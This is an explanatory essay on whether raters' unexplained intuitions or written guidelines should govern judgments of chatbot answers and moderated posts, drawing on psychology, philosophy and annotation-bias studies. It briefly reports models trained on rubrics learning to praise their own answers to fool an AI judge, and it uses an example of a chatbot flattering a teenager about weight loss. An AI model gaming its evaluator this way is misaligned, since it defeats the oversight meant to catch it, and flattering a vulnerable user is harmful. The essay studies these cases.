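Guidelines also differ from the formulas in this research because researchers could measure how well a formula predicted the outcome. A company usually writes its guidelines from discussion and experience, and may never check them against harm to users. Meehl's successors have shown that tested rules tend to predict outcomes better than people do, but this gives weaker support to untested rules.

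### What noise costs

*Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, explains why inconsistency is harmful even when the average judgment is right. It defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. In the book's study of one insurance company, underwriters independently set prices for the same cases. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by 10% or 15%, but the median difference was 55%.

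The book uses "noise" to cover both lasting differences between people, such as a severe judge and a lenient one, and day-to-day variation in one person's judgments (occasion noise). Only occasion noise is certain to be worthless. A lasting difference between two raters may be a moral disagreement, and removing it means deciding which of them is right.

The authors' central equation separates two sources of error:

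$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10 for harmfulness, and five raters give it 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8. Their average is 6, so the bias is zero. The errors are −3, −1, 0, 2 and 2, and the mean squared error is 3.6. If guidelines lead all five raters to give a 5, the noise disappears, the bias is −1, and the mean squared error falls to 1. If guidelines lead all five to give a 4, it rises to 4. The raters agree perfectly in both cases, but guidelines reduce error only when the bias they introduce is smaller than the noise they remove.

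A company could also keep the five free ratings and average them, which gives the right answer in this example. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also recommend averaging independent judgments, though this requires more raters and can't correct an error that most of them share. They would still allow intuition, but would delay the overall judgment until people had assessed the parts of a case separately. They discuss the objection that strict rules may freeze moral values that ought to change, but they don't think it justifies the amount of noise they found.

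### People who cannot give a reason

Consistency doesn't guarantee that a moral intuition carries information either, since someone might reach the same verdict every time without having a reason for it. The best-known evidence for this comes from Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding. In *Moral dumbfounding*, a report from Lund University's psychology department, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed 31 University of Virginia students about a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once. When a student mentioned a harm, such as the risk of a disabled child, an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. The share of students who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. The other 68% held to their verdict, and many said something like "I just know it's wrong".

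Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had good reasons and that the interviewer had talked them out of giving those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that the relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would come of it.

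The researchers then ran a version of the original interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. Those who heard the interviewer insist that no harm had occurred or would occur all kept their verdict, but their average number of reasons fell from two to about 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 accepted the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so they seemed dumbfounded. But none of the 21 had come to believe that the siblings would escape bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction to 17 students, all agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to do so, or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed.

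In a third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking reasons only if they believed the story's assurances and held that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is hurt. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student. Disgust at the story no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers controlled for whether a student expected the relationship to suffer.

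McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, replied that people can accept a reason someone offers them without having based their judgment on it. A man who turns down a swim because it is too much effort may agree when a friend says the beach will be crowded, even though the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. They therefore excluded only people who had also given the reason in their own words when asked to explain their verdict. In two of their three studies, they also checked whether people applied their principle about harm consistently, for example to boxing and contact sports.

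In the largest study, 88 of 502 people (17.5%) chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". With the stricter criteria, 69 (just under 14%) still counted as dumbfounded. The most telling result is that, of the 125 participants who saw nothing wrong in what the siblings did, 66 had endorsed one of the two principles that Royzman and colleagues treated as reasons for condemning it. Endorsing a principle evidently doesn't show that it guides someone's verdict. But the test with boxing is severe, because a person can consistently think that the sport is worth the risk of injury and that the siblings' curiosity wasn't worth the risk to their family.

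Other experiments suggest that reasons do affect these verdicts. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, found that people judged harmless taboo violations more harshly after the researchers pointed out harms that could have happened. In an experiment with 1,686 people, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) found that people with an extra mental task gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded. So a hurried rater may fail to explain a reaction she could have explained with more time.

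A judgment without a stated reason may therefore be groundless, meaning nothing about the case supports it, or tacit, meaning something does but the rater can't say what. Asking the rater to explain won't settle which it is, but changing the case might. In the case of the chatbot that gives a teenage girl advice on losing weight and praises her self-control, a researcher could delete the praise and show raters the reply again. If a rater's unease disappears, she was responding to the praise, even if she never mentioned it. If she feels the same about every version, including a plainly harmless one, her unease probably has little to do with the advice.

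If Royzman and colleagues are right, most people who seem unable to explain a moral judgment do have reasons, and will state them when nobody argues back. A company could then collect those reasons and add the good ones to its guidelines, and it would lose few warnings by excluding feelings. If McHugh and colleagues are right, a minority of people can't give reasons that a guideline writer could use, and the company still can't tell whether their judgments have a tacit basis or none at all.

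### Reactions to the wrong feature

A reaction can also have a clear cause that has no moral importance. In a 1972 article, the philosopher Peter Singer compared a child drowning in front of us with a child dying of hunger in a distant country. Most people feel a strong duty to rescue the first child and a much weaker one to donate money for the second. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference and that our feelings therefore mislead us.

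In 2005 he extended this argument with psychological research on the trolley problem by Joshua Greene, the critic of Railton's optimism about moral feelings. In the problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but most think it wrong to save the five by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Greene argues that the idea of pushing someone sets off an emotional alarm, while the idea of flipping a switch doesn't. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* describes the same theory applied to people who refuse to smother a baby. Greene attributes their refusal to emotion, and judgments that favour the greatest overall benefit to slower, controlled reasoning.

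Singer also argues that we evolved a strong aversion to killing at close range, but none to killing by flipping a switch, because people could kill only at close range for most of human history. He sees no reason why an act should be worse because our distant ancestors could have done it.

In 2009, Greene and colleagues tested whether physical force affects moral judgments. They found that 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, while 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found that physical force affected judgments in every cultural group. If Singer and Greene are right that force is morally irrelevant, a company could not remove this error by averaging ratings from around the world.

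Greene's account of the mechanism is less secure. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports that people who rejected such sacrifices were still sensitive to the argument for them, even while performing a demanding second task. Both sides of the conflict may therefore come from intuition, with reasoning contributing less than Greene supposed. The debunking argument could still hold, because it depends on which feature people react to, not on which mental process produces the reaction.

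In the best reply, Selim Berker argued in 2009 that an experiment can show that people respond to physical force, but not that the force is morally irrelevant. Calling it irrelevant is a moral judgment, which we seem to reach by intuition. Singer's conclusion also depends on the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he treats as a more rational kind of intuition. A defender of ordinary feelings can add that the aversion to pushing people off bridges serves us very well in real life, where such violence almost never saves anyone.

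Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise but thinks a modest one is enough. Hardly anyone, when asked directly, would say that the rightness of a killing depends on whether the killer used his hands or a switch. But Berker is right about the logic, and his point also applies to ratings. A company can use experiments to learn which features its raters react to, but someone still has to decide which ones should count. That decision is easier for a user's dialect than for physical force.

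### Prejudice in the labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two large collections of Twitter posts that paid raters had labelled for offensive or abusive language. A program used the words in each post to estimate how likely the post was to be in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and write. That estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

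Models trained on the labels then learned the same pattern. One wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive posts in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the dialect associated with white Americans. Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the second sentence is harmless in African American English.

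To see whether instructions could change the labels, Sap and colleagues recruited three separate groups of raters to label 1,351 posts. The control group saw only the post. The dialect group also saw the dialect the software had detected, and the race group also saw the author's likely race. Both the dialect and race groups read that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The percentages below are the share of "yes" answers for posts in African American English.

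| Group | Offensive to you? | Could be offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

A short written instruction about dialect reduced the share of posts that raters thought could offend someone by nearly a quarter, and one about race reduced it by more than a quarter. The instructions had less effect on whether the raters themselves were offended, and only the race instruction made a statistically significant difference there. For defenders of guidelines, this is close to a model case, because the instructions supplied a fact that the raters had not taken into account.

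The raters may also have been trying to avoid looking prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The instructions for the race group included examples in which similar sentences by Black authors counted as harmless, so some raters may have just followed the examples. The researchers had no separate measure of whether the posts hurt anyone. They reasonably assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

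Someone also has to notice a prejudice before writing a guideline against it. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in all five of the datasets it examined. If the people writing the guidelines share a prejudice, or never think of it, raters may apply it more consistently than before. A rule that banned every post containing "ass", for example, would produce excellent agreement among raters but treat speakers of African American English badly.

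Raters' labels also vary with their personal attitudes. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues asked 109 American raters to judge whether posts addressed to seven public figures were hate speech against women. The raters also completed questionnaires on politics, personality, morality and sexism. Those who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women have special feminine virtues and need protection, were less accurate (a correlation of −0.47) and labelled more posts as hate speech (0.48). Hostile sexism was only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.17).

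Accuracy in this study means agreement with experts. Two of the researchers labelled the posts, and a third, a specialist in discrimination law, reviewed their work and settled disagreements. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are not the ground truth. The experts considered 90 of the 140 posts not hateful, so a rater who never reported hate speech would have agreed with them about 64% of the time. On average, the 109 raters did no better in the first round. Because most of the posts were not hateful, raters who flag a lot tend to lose accuracy whatever their attitudes, which may explain part of the link with benevolent sexism.

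Raters who cared more about making their actions match their moral principles tended to agree less with the experts. This correlation was even stronger (−0.61), and it complicates the idea that disagreement with the experts reflects prejudice. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that raters had to suppress their own values to match the experts. If so, a low score may show that a rater kept to her own view of hate speech, which could be worse than the experts' view or just different. Hettiachchi and colleagues also summarize a 2022 follow-up by Sap and others, in which raters with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. That pattern is harder to excuse as a difference in values.

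The researchers also interviewed nine other raters, who gave examples of plain noise. One said that on a day when he was annoyed at how sensitive everyone had become, he might decide that a post wasn't hate speech. Several put the instructions ahead of their own opinions because they feared losing their pay. But more detailed instructions didn't always help. The second round offered five categories of hate speech with definitions and examples, yet agreement rose only from 0.15 to 0.16 on a measure similar to kappa. The raters were spending about 15 seconds on each post, which left too little time to apply the guidelines and remove much of the noise.

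### Rules that people can contest

The fairness argument for guidelines would apply even if raters' feelings were reasonably accurate. When a company removes a post under a written rule, the person who posted it can ask which rule it broke, check whether it did, and point to similar posts the company left up. She can also argue that the rule is bad. If the company removed the post because it made a moderator uneasy, she has no rule to check or dispute. The European Union's Digital Services Act reflects this idea by requiring platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post.

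McHugh and colleagues also worry that people who defend a moral position without giving reasons, and keep it even when they know they are inconsistent, make it difficult to hold the debate that public policy is supposed to rest on. Nussbaum similarly objects to disgust because it gives a person no claim about a wrong to present to others.

Written rules don't automatically provide these benefits. Users can't dispute guidelines they have never seen, and it took a whistleblower to share Facebook's 300 pages. A moderator who dislikes a post can look for a rule that fits, as Haidt thinks people look for arguments after they have judged. The stated reason is then not the real one, but someone else can still check it.

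People can also examine raters' feelings in aggregate. Sap and colleagues found the bias against African American English by comparing many thousands of labels, and no one could have found it by questioning a single rater about a single post. A company could run such checks on raters' unexplained reactions to discover which groups those reactions disadvantage. This would do little for someone whose post was removed, because she couldn't learn from a pattern across thousands of labels why a moderator objected to hers.

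The argument is weaker for chatbot training, where a low rating usually punishes nobody. A user has no obvious right to know why raters preferred one draft of an answer to another. But if raters dislike the way some people speak, a model trained on their choices may serve those people worse. A developer who had recorded only the raters' preferences would then have no written criterion to correct.

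## The view that intuition should raise concerns and written criteria should settle them

Someone can accept that raters sometimes notice a problem before they can describe it and still think their feelings are too unreliable to decide the verdict. On this view, a rater's unease is a reason to look at an answer again, but the verdict has to rest on something that people can state, check and apply to similar answers. In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, a joint interview with Daniel Kahneman, Gary Klein, a psychologist who has long studied experts' intuitions, similarly calls a gut feeling "an important data point" that one must then evaluate deliberately.

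Suppose a rater flags an answer that passed every item on the rubric, and a second reader checks it against the same rubric. Unless the rater made a mistake, the answer will pass again and the flag will have no effect. So the view works only if the second reader may also decide that the rubric is incomplete and propose a new criterion.

### Judgments and principles that correct each other

Philosophers have long used this kind of two-way correction, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts with her moral judgments and looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either one. She also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree.

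Suppose a rater is uneasy about the chatbot that praised a teenage girl's self-control while advising her on losing weight. A guideline writer might respond by drafting a criterion against praising people for eating less. She then tries it on other answers and finds that it would lower the score of an answer encouraging a diabetic man who has kept to his doctor's diet. That encouragement seems fine, so she narrows the criterion to users who may be at risk of an eating disorder. If every criterion she tried had absurd results elsewhere, she might conclude that the rater's reaction was a mistake.

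Rawls wanted to admit only "considered" judgments, made by people who are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the result. He also proposed to discard judgments that people make with hesitation, which would exclude most unexplained unease at the start. Joseph Raz and Carl Knight both object that a hesitant judgment should not be ignored beforehand just because it will probably be rejected during reflection. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. If he keeps only his confident judgments, he discards the ones most likely to correct his views.

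Confidence is also a poor filter because people can stay confident in their judgments even after learning that those judgments are unreliable. Kahneman and Klein recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A company that kept only its raters' confident reactions might easily keep the wrong ones.

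Reflection doesn't guarantee good results either. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that nobody has shown why a person's initial moral beliefs should be credible, so a set of beliefs may fit together perfectly and still be false. Defenders reply that someone who has weighed all the rival principles and arguments is at least better placed than someone who hasn't. Peter Singer complains that the method is close to vacuous, since its users treat any criticism as one more thing to reflect on. His complaint has some force here, because a company told to "revise the rubric or overrule the rater" still has to choose between them, and in practice it would need evidence about users to do so.

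### The army interview

Kahneman's attempt to combine intuition with written criteria also began in the Israeli army. He tells the story in Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, a podcast interview. In 1955 he was a lieutenant with a degree in psychology and mathematics, and the army told him to design an interview for combat soldiers. The existing interviewers, who were bright and well trained, would talk to a recruit, form an impression and give one score for how good a soldier he would be. According to Klein, in *When to Consult Your Intuition*, these interviews took 15 to 20 minutes, and the scores were little use in predicting how recruits did.

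Kahneman had just read Meehl's book comparing professionals with formulas. He chose six traits, among them responsibility, sociability and what he called masculine pride, and wrote a set of questions for each. Interviewers had to score a recruit on one trait before going on to the next. They found this almost humiliating, and one complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to finish the six ratings, close their eyes, and then judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

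A few months later the army had information on how the soldiers had turned out, and the new interview predicted this much better than the old one. To Kahneman's surprise, the closing intuitive rating predicted it as well as the average of the six trait scores did. The rating also added information that the trait scores lacked, so the army used both in the final score. He gives no correlations, so we can't tell how much it added.

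So the closing rating was informative, although interviewers' intuition had been nearly worthless under the old procedure. Kahneman's explanation is that people in an unstructured interview form an impression very quickly and spend the rest of the time justifying it. If they wait, they can base their impression on facts they have collected separately.

The interview doesn't quite match the middle view, though. An interviewer's intuition counted directly towards a recruit's score, rather than prompting a second interview, and nobody had to explain it. The result therefore supports giving intuition limited weight in the decision itself, beyond using it to raise concerns.

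How much intuition adds also depends on how good the written questions are. Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982), in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, tested a questionnaire that the army could give to groups of recruits. It predicted performance in basic training, as judged by commanders and fellow soldiers, about as well as the interview did, and they recommended it because it was cheaper. If the interview scores still included the closing rating, a better set of written questions had made up for losing the interviewer's intuition.

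### Before or after the criteria

A company could copy the army by adding one overall rating to the end of each rubric, which would take a few seconds per answer. Klein, however, would often ask for the impression first. He argues that breaking a choice into parts destroys or distorts a first impression. Kahneman worries instead that a rater who already dislikes an answer will also mark it down for accuracy and tone.

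Klein suggests nine conditions for deciding whether to start with intuition or leave it until last. People should leave it until last if they have little experience or need to justify the choice to colleagues. But criteria made up on the fly may miss important things and keep people from noticing them, which is a reason to start with intuition. These conditions conflict in rating, because many raters have little experience of the harm that answers cause, but a language model may have written the rubric minutes earlier.

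A similar argument in philosophy supports recording reactions early. Alice Baderin proposes that philosophers test their principles against the public's judgments about particular cases, because those judgments don't already reflect the principles. A rater who has spent months applying guidelines may no longer make judgments that are independent of them.

A company could test this fairly easily by having a random half of its raters give the overall rating first and the other half give it last, then seeing which ratings better predict users' complaints. It could also have one rater give only an impression while another scores the criteria. That keeps the two judgments independent but requires twice as many raters.

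### Recording unease and checking it

A free-text field is easy to add, but somebody has to read the comments. In Google's study of strange pictures, such a field brought out concerns missing from the list of harms, but a few raters wrote many of the comments. A company that relies on comments will mostly hear from raters who like writing them, and will hear less about reactions that raters can't describe.

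For concerns that raters can't explain, a form could offer the option "something is wrong but I cannot say what". It takes one click, and the rater doesn't have to invent a reason. She would still give the label the guidelines require, so the company could later compare her label and her reaction each with what happened to users. There seems to be no published trial of such an option, and raters might misuse it. Those who fear for their pay may never click it, or may click it whenever they are unsure, to protect themselves.

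In the earlier illustration with 1,000 chatbot answers, 12 of the 110 flags were correct, or about one in nine. If raters flagged twice as many harmless answers without catching any more harmful ones, only 12 of 208 flags would be correct, or about one in 17. A company can watch for this by counting how often each rater uses the option. It can also show raters some of the same answers again a few weeks later to see whether the unease recurs.

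Referring an answer to a second reader costs more, because this person needs more time and expertise than the rater had. If a reader spent ten minutes on each of the original 110 flags, the work would take just over 18 hours for every 1,000 answers. The company should mix in some unflagged answers without telling the reader which they are, because she may keep looking for a fault in an answer she knows was flagged. Her review of the unflagged answers would also help the company estimate how many problems the raters missed.

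### Turning reactions into criteria

When several raters are uneasy about similar answers, the company can try to find out why. The encyclopedia describes a version of reflective equilibrium modelled on Socrates, who questioned his pupils until their "inarticulate hunches" became explicit beliefs. The pupils might then endorse those beliefs, or revise them if they conflicted with other beliefs they held.

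Researchers have done something like this with nurses. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't say how. The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, interviewing the nurses about particular incidents to find the cues behind their decisions without relying on the nurses' own theories. They identified a range of cues, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses.

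This is the best evidence for the middle view, because reactions that people hadn't put into words became criteria that others could learn. But the case is unusually favourable. A blood test soon shows whether a nurse was right, so nurses can learn from experience and researchers can check what they report. Raters seldom get comparable feedback. Interviewing them about individual answers would also take many hours, and a company would have to test each new criterion on old answers to see which others it would rule out.

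Sometimes raters can name the criteria but not how much each should count. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) infers the weights from raters' choices between pairs of answers. The researchers tested this method on 80 raters' own scores for the separate criteria. Each choice rules out some combinations of weights, and sometimes none are left. Suppose a rater prefers a more accurate answer to a friendlier one, then prefers the friendlier answer in another pair where the differences are exactly the same. No fixed weights for accuracy and friendliness can explain both choices. She may have been careless, or she may have been reacting to something that isn't on the rubric, so it would be worth asking her. The researchers found that even when some set of weights does fit, the verdicts it produces still need a separate check.

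### A language model that proposes the criteria

Interviewing raters is too slow to keep up with training, during which a model can pick up new faults at any time. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) instead use a language model to notice faults and write criteria. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They mention that developers had already seen models trained on rubrics learn to praise their own answers, for example by announcing that the following advice was the most relevant, and that this often misled the AI judge. Few people writing a rubric in advance would think to forbid this.

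The OnlineRubrics method starts with a rubric that people wrote for each request. During training, the system takes one answer from the current model and another from an earlier version. A separate language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns the useful ones into new criteria and gives each a weight. The system does this for eight pairs of answers and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The AI judge then applies both the old and new criteria.

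Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a simple model of what a rubric leaves out. As before, let $v_i$ be 1 if an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be that criterion's weight. The true quality of the answer is

$$U = \sum_{\text{written}} w_i v_i + \sum_{\text{unwritten}} w_i v_i$$

A rubric measures only the first sum. They prove that the resulting error in each training step can't exceed a limit proportional to the total weight of the unwritten criteria, so writing down more of them lowers the limit. The proof assumes that every criterion on the rubric belongs there and has the right weight. A mistaken new criterion would introduce an error that the limit doesn't cover.

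They tested the method on a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| What the training rewarded | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| One overall score from an AI judge | 42.2% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
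| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus new criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| The same, plus new criteria from pairs of answers | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

The criteria drawn from pairs gave the best result in every column. But AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and correcting for length shrinks the gain over the human-written rubric from 8.6 percentage points to 2.4. None of these tests measured harm to users.

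OnlineRubrics automates only part of the middle view, because no person reacts to the answers. The language model can propose only criteria that it can put into words, and it looks only for differences. If the current and earlier versions of the model being trained both flatter the user, the language model has no difference to report, but a human rater might dislike both answers. Rezaei and colleagues describe the method as only a step towards recovering the full set of criteria.

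A company could instead give the language model pairs of answers in which a human rater disliked one without knowing why. The model would generate possible reasons, and the rater could test each one by reading a version of the answer without the suspect feature.

### Testers' impressions before a release

Laboratories have begun to publish some of their testers' impressions. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, included an "Impressions" section for the first time. Anthropic explained that subtle aspects of a model's character are often hard to capture in formal evaluations. Staff who had tested the model supplied outputs they found striking, revealing or amusing.

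*Section 7*, an independent summary of those pages, calls the observations illustrative rather than evidential. Staff found that the model's advice felt like a trusted friend's, but that the model tended to end conversations earlier than users expected. They also found its mistakes subtler and harder to check than those of earlier models. Most of these impressions are specific enough to test. For instance, a developer could count how often a conversation ends while the user still has something to ask.

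Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic gives informal reports more weight, listing casual reports from pilot use among the primary evidence on whether the model behaved as intended, alongside automated monitoring and audits. But Anthropic decided against a general release largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so the case doesn't show what the company would do if testers felt uneasy about a model that had passed its tests. OpenAI faced that choice with GPT-4o, and has since promised that such concerns can stop a launch.

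### Reactions that never become criteria

Defenders of intuition can object that the middle view still loses some warnings. A second reader who needs a stated reason will dismiss an accurate reaction if nobody manages to explain it.

One answer is to use examples in place of rules. The encyclopedia discusses a form of reflective equilibrium without principles, in which a person only has to make her judgments consistent with one another. A company could keep a file of answers that experts have judged harmful and ask raters whether a new answer resembles them. People are good at recognizing resemblances they can't define, as Polanyi's example of a friend's face shows. Raters would disagree about resemblance more than about a yes-or-no criterion, but they could point to the example they had in mind.

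A company could also judge a rater's reactions by how accurate they have been in the past. If real complaints from users had repeatedly followed one rater's unexplained flags, it would be foolish to ignore her next flag because she couldn't explain it. The Israeli army used its interviewers' closing ratings for much the same reason. Under this approach, written criteria no longer always decide the outcome, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the verdict is used for. An unexplained reaction could reasonably lower the score of a chatbot's draft answer, but it shouldn't be enough to remove someone's post.

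### Prejudice and overuse

Defenders of guidelines have a different worry, which is that flags could bring back the prejudices that guidelines keep out. This can happen even if a fair second reader reviews every flag and clears every harmless post. Suppose raters have passed 1,000 posts in African American English and 1,000 in another dialect, and 20 posts in each group do break a rule. Raters feel uneasy about, and flag, 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, for reasons unrelated to the rules. On average, the second reader will then find four violations in the first group and two in the second. Speakers of African American English lose twice as many posts, although both groups broke the rules equally often.

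New criteria could make this worse. If a company writes rules only about what its raters flag as disturbing, a prejudice may end up in the guidelines under a neutral description, and a second reader who shares the prejudice won't notice. More careful thought may not help much either. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

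A company can check for unequal flagging by having second readers examine a random sample of all posts, flagged or not. In the example, they would find the same rate of violations in both dialects, so the company would know that its raters were responding to dialect rather than rule-breaking when they felt uneasy. It could then stop using flags to choose which of those posts to review. The random sample costs extra, but a company that reviews only flagged posts would see twice as many violations in one dialect and might take that as proof that its raters were right.

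## Does unexplained unease predict harm?

Recording raters' unease and sending it to a second reader is worthwhile only if the outputs that make raters uneasy are harmful more often than outputs picked at random, and include some harmful ones that the written criteria miss. No published study appears to have tested this on AI outputs by recording raters' reactions and later finding out which outputs hurt someone. The GPT-4o launch is a single case in which a hunch proved right. Other evidence comes from psychologists' work on when intuition becomes accurate, from doctors who noted a gut feeling about a sick child before anyone knew the diagnosis, and from people who guessed which online discussions would end in insults.

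### Two conditions for accurate intuition

Kahneman and Klein both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", though they had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment. On Simon's account, a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the judgment. A commander who senses that a house is about to collapse is recognizing its resemblance to others that did, even if he can't say how they are alike.

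This can work only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. Burning buildings and sick babies show such signs. Share prices don't, because any public sign of a future rise would already have raised the price. Long-term politics doesn't seem to either, since Philip Tetlock found that experts forecast it no better than ordinary newspaper readers did.

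The person also needs enough practice to learn the cues, with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's idea of a "wicked" environment, in which people learn the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease, which seemed to confirm his intuition.

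People who are skilled at one task may not be skilled at another, even within the same job. Auditors who are expert at checking what customers owe a firm may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it, because good and bad intuitions feel alike.

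### How raters measure up

Whether a chatbot's reply hurts someone depends partly on the reader, and the rater may know nothing about the user beyond the request. Some cues could still predict harm. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because good bets win more often over many hands, even though any one of them may lose. Similarly, manipulative replies might do harm more often than others, even though most do none. Slow and diffuse harms, such as a gradual shift in a whole population's beliefs, seem more like the political events that experts forecast poorly in Tetlock's research.

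Raters get much worse feedback, since they almost never hear whether an answer did harm. If the company checks a rater's work, it usually compares her label with the guidelines or with other raters' labels, which teaches her to predict the guidelines. If her unease was justified but her label broke the guidelines, she hears only that she was wrong. Rating may therefore be what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment.

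But raters have also learned from life outside the job, so their sense that a chatbot is flattering someone may deserve some trust. Kahneman and Klein note that anyone can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone. Raters are less likely to have good intuitions about a slightly wrong drug dose, or about how a chatbot can deepen a delusion over several weeks.

Kahneman and Klein give the approval of personal loans as an example of work to hand over to a formula. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, so formulas have largely replaced loan officers' impressions, and the decisions have become fairer, faster and cheaper. Harmful chatbot answers are also rare, and the signs of them may be just as weak. But to use a formula, people must be confident that it includes the right variables, have a measurable outcome and a stock of similar cases, and expect circumstances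 to stay fairly stable. Guidelines for chatbots are mostly untested, and they also have to apply to new models with faults that no earlier model had.

### A gut feeling about a sick child

Nearly all the feverish children family doctors see get better by themselves, and hospital records later show which ones were seriously ill. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied 3,890 children with an acute illness who had seen a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, the doctor recorded whether the child's history, appearance and examination suggested a serious illness (the clinical impression) and whether they had an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why (the gut feeling). A panel that didn't know what the doctors had recorded then decided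 which children had a serious infection, such as pneumonia.

Doctors had the clinical impression that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. These children correspond to chatbot answers that pass a rubric.

| | Gut feeling | No gut feeling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious infection | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| No serious infection | 44 | 3,319 | 3,363 |
| Total | 46 | 3,323 | 3,369 |

Acting on the feeling could have caught two of the six missed infections, but it would also have raised 44 false alarms. About 4% of the children who prompted a gut feeling had a serious infection, compared with only 0.2% of all these children, so a gut feeling made one about 24 times as likely.

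Medical researchers often express this as a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a sign is among people who have a disease and people who don't:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{2/6}{44/3{,}363} \approx 25.5$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the feeling carried no information. The doctors' feelings added information to their explicit assessments, because they distinguished between children whom the doctors had explicitly assessed the same way.

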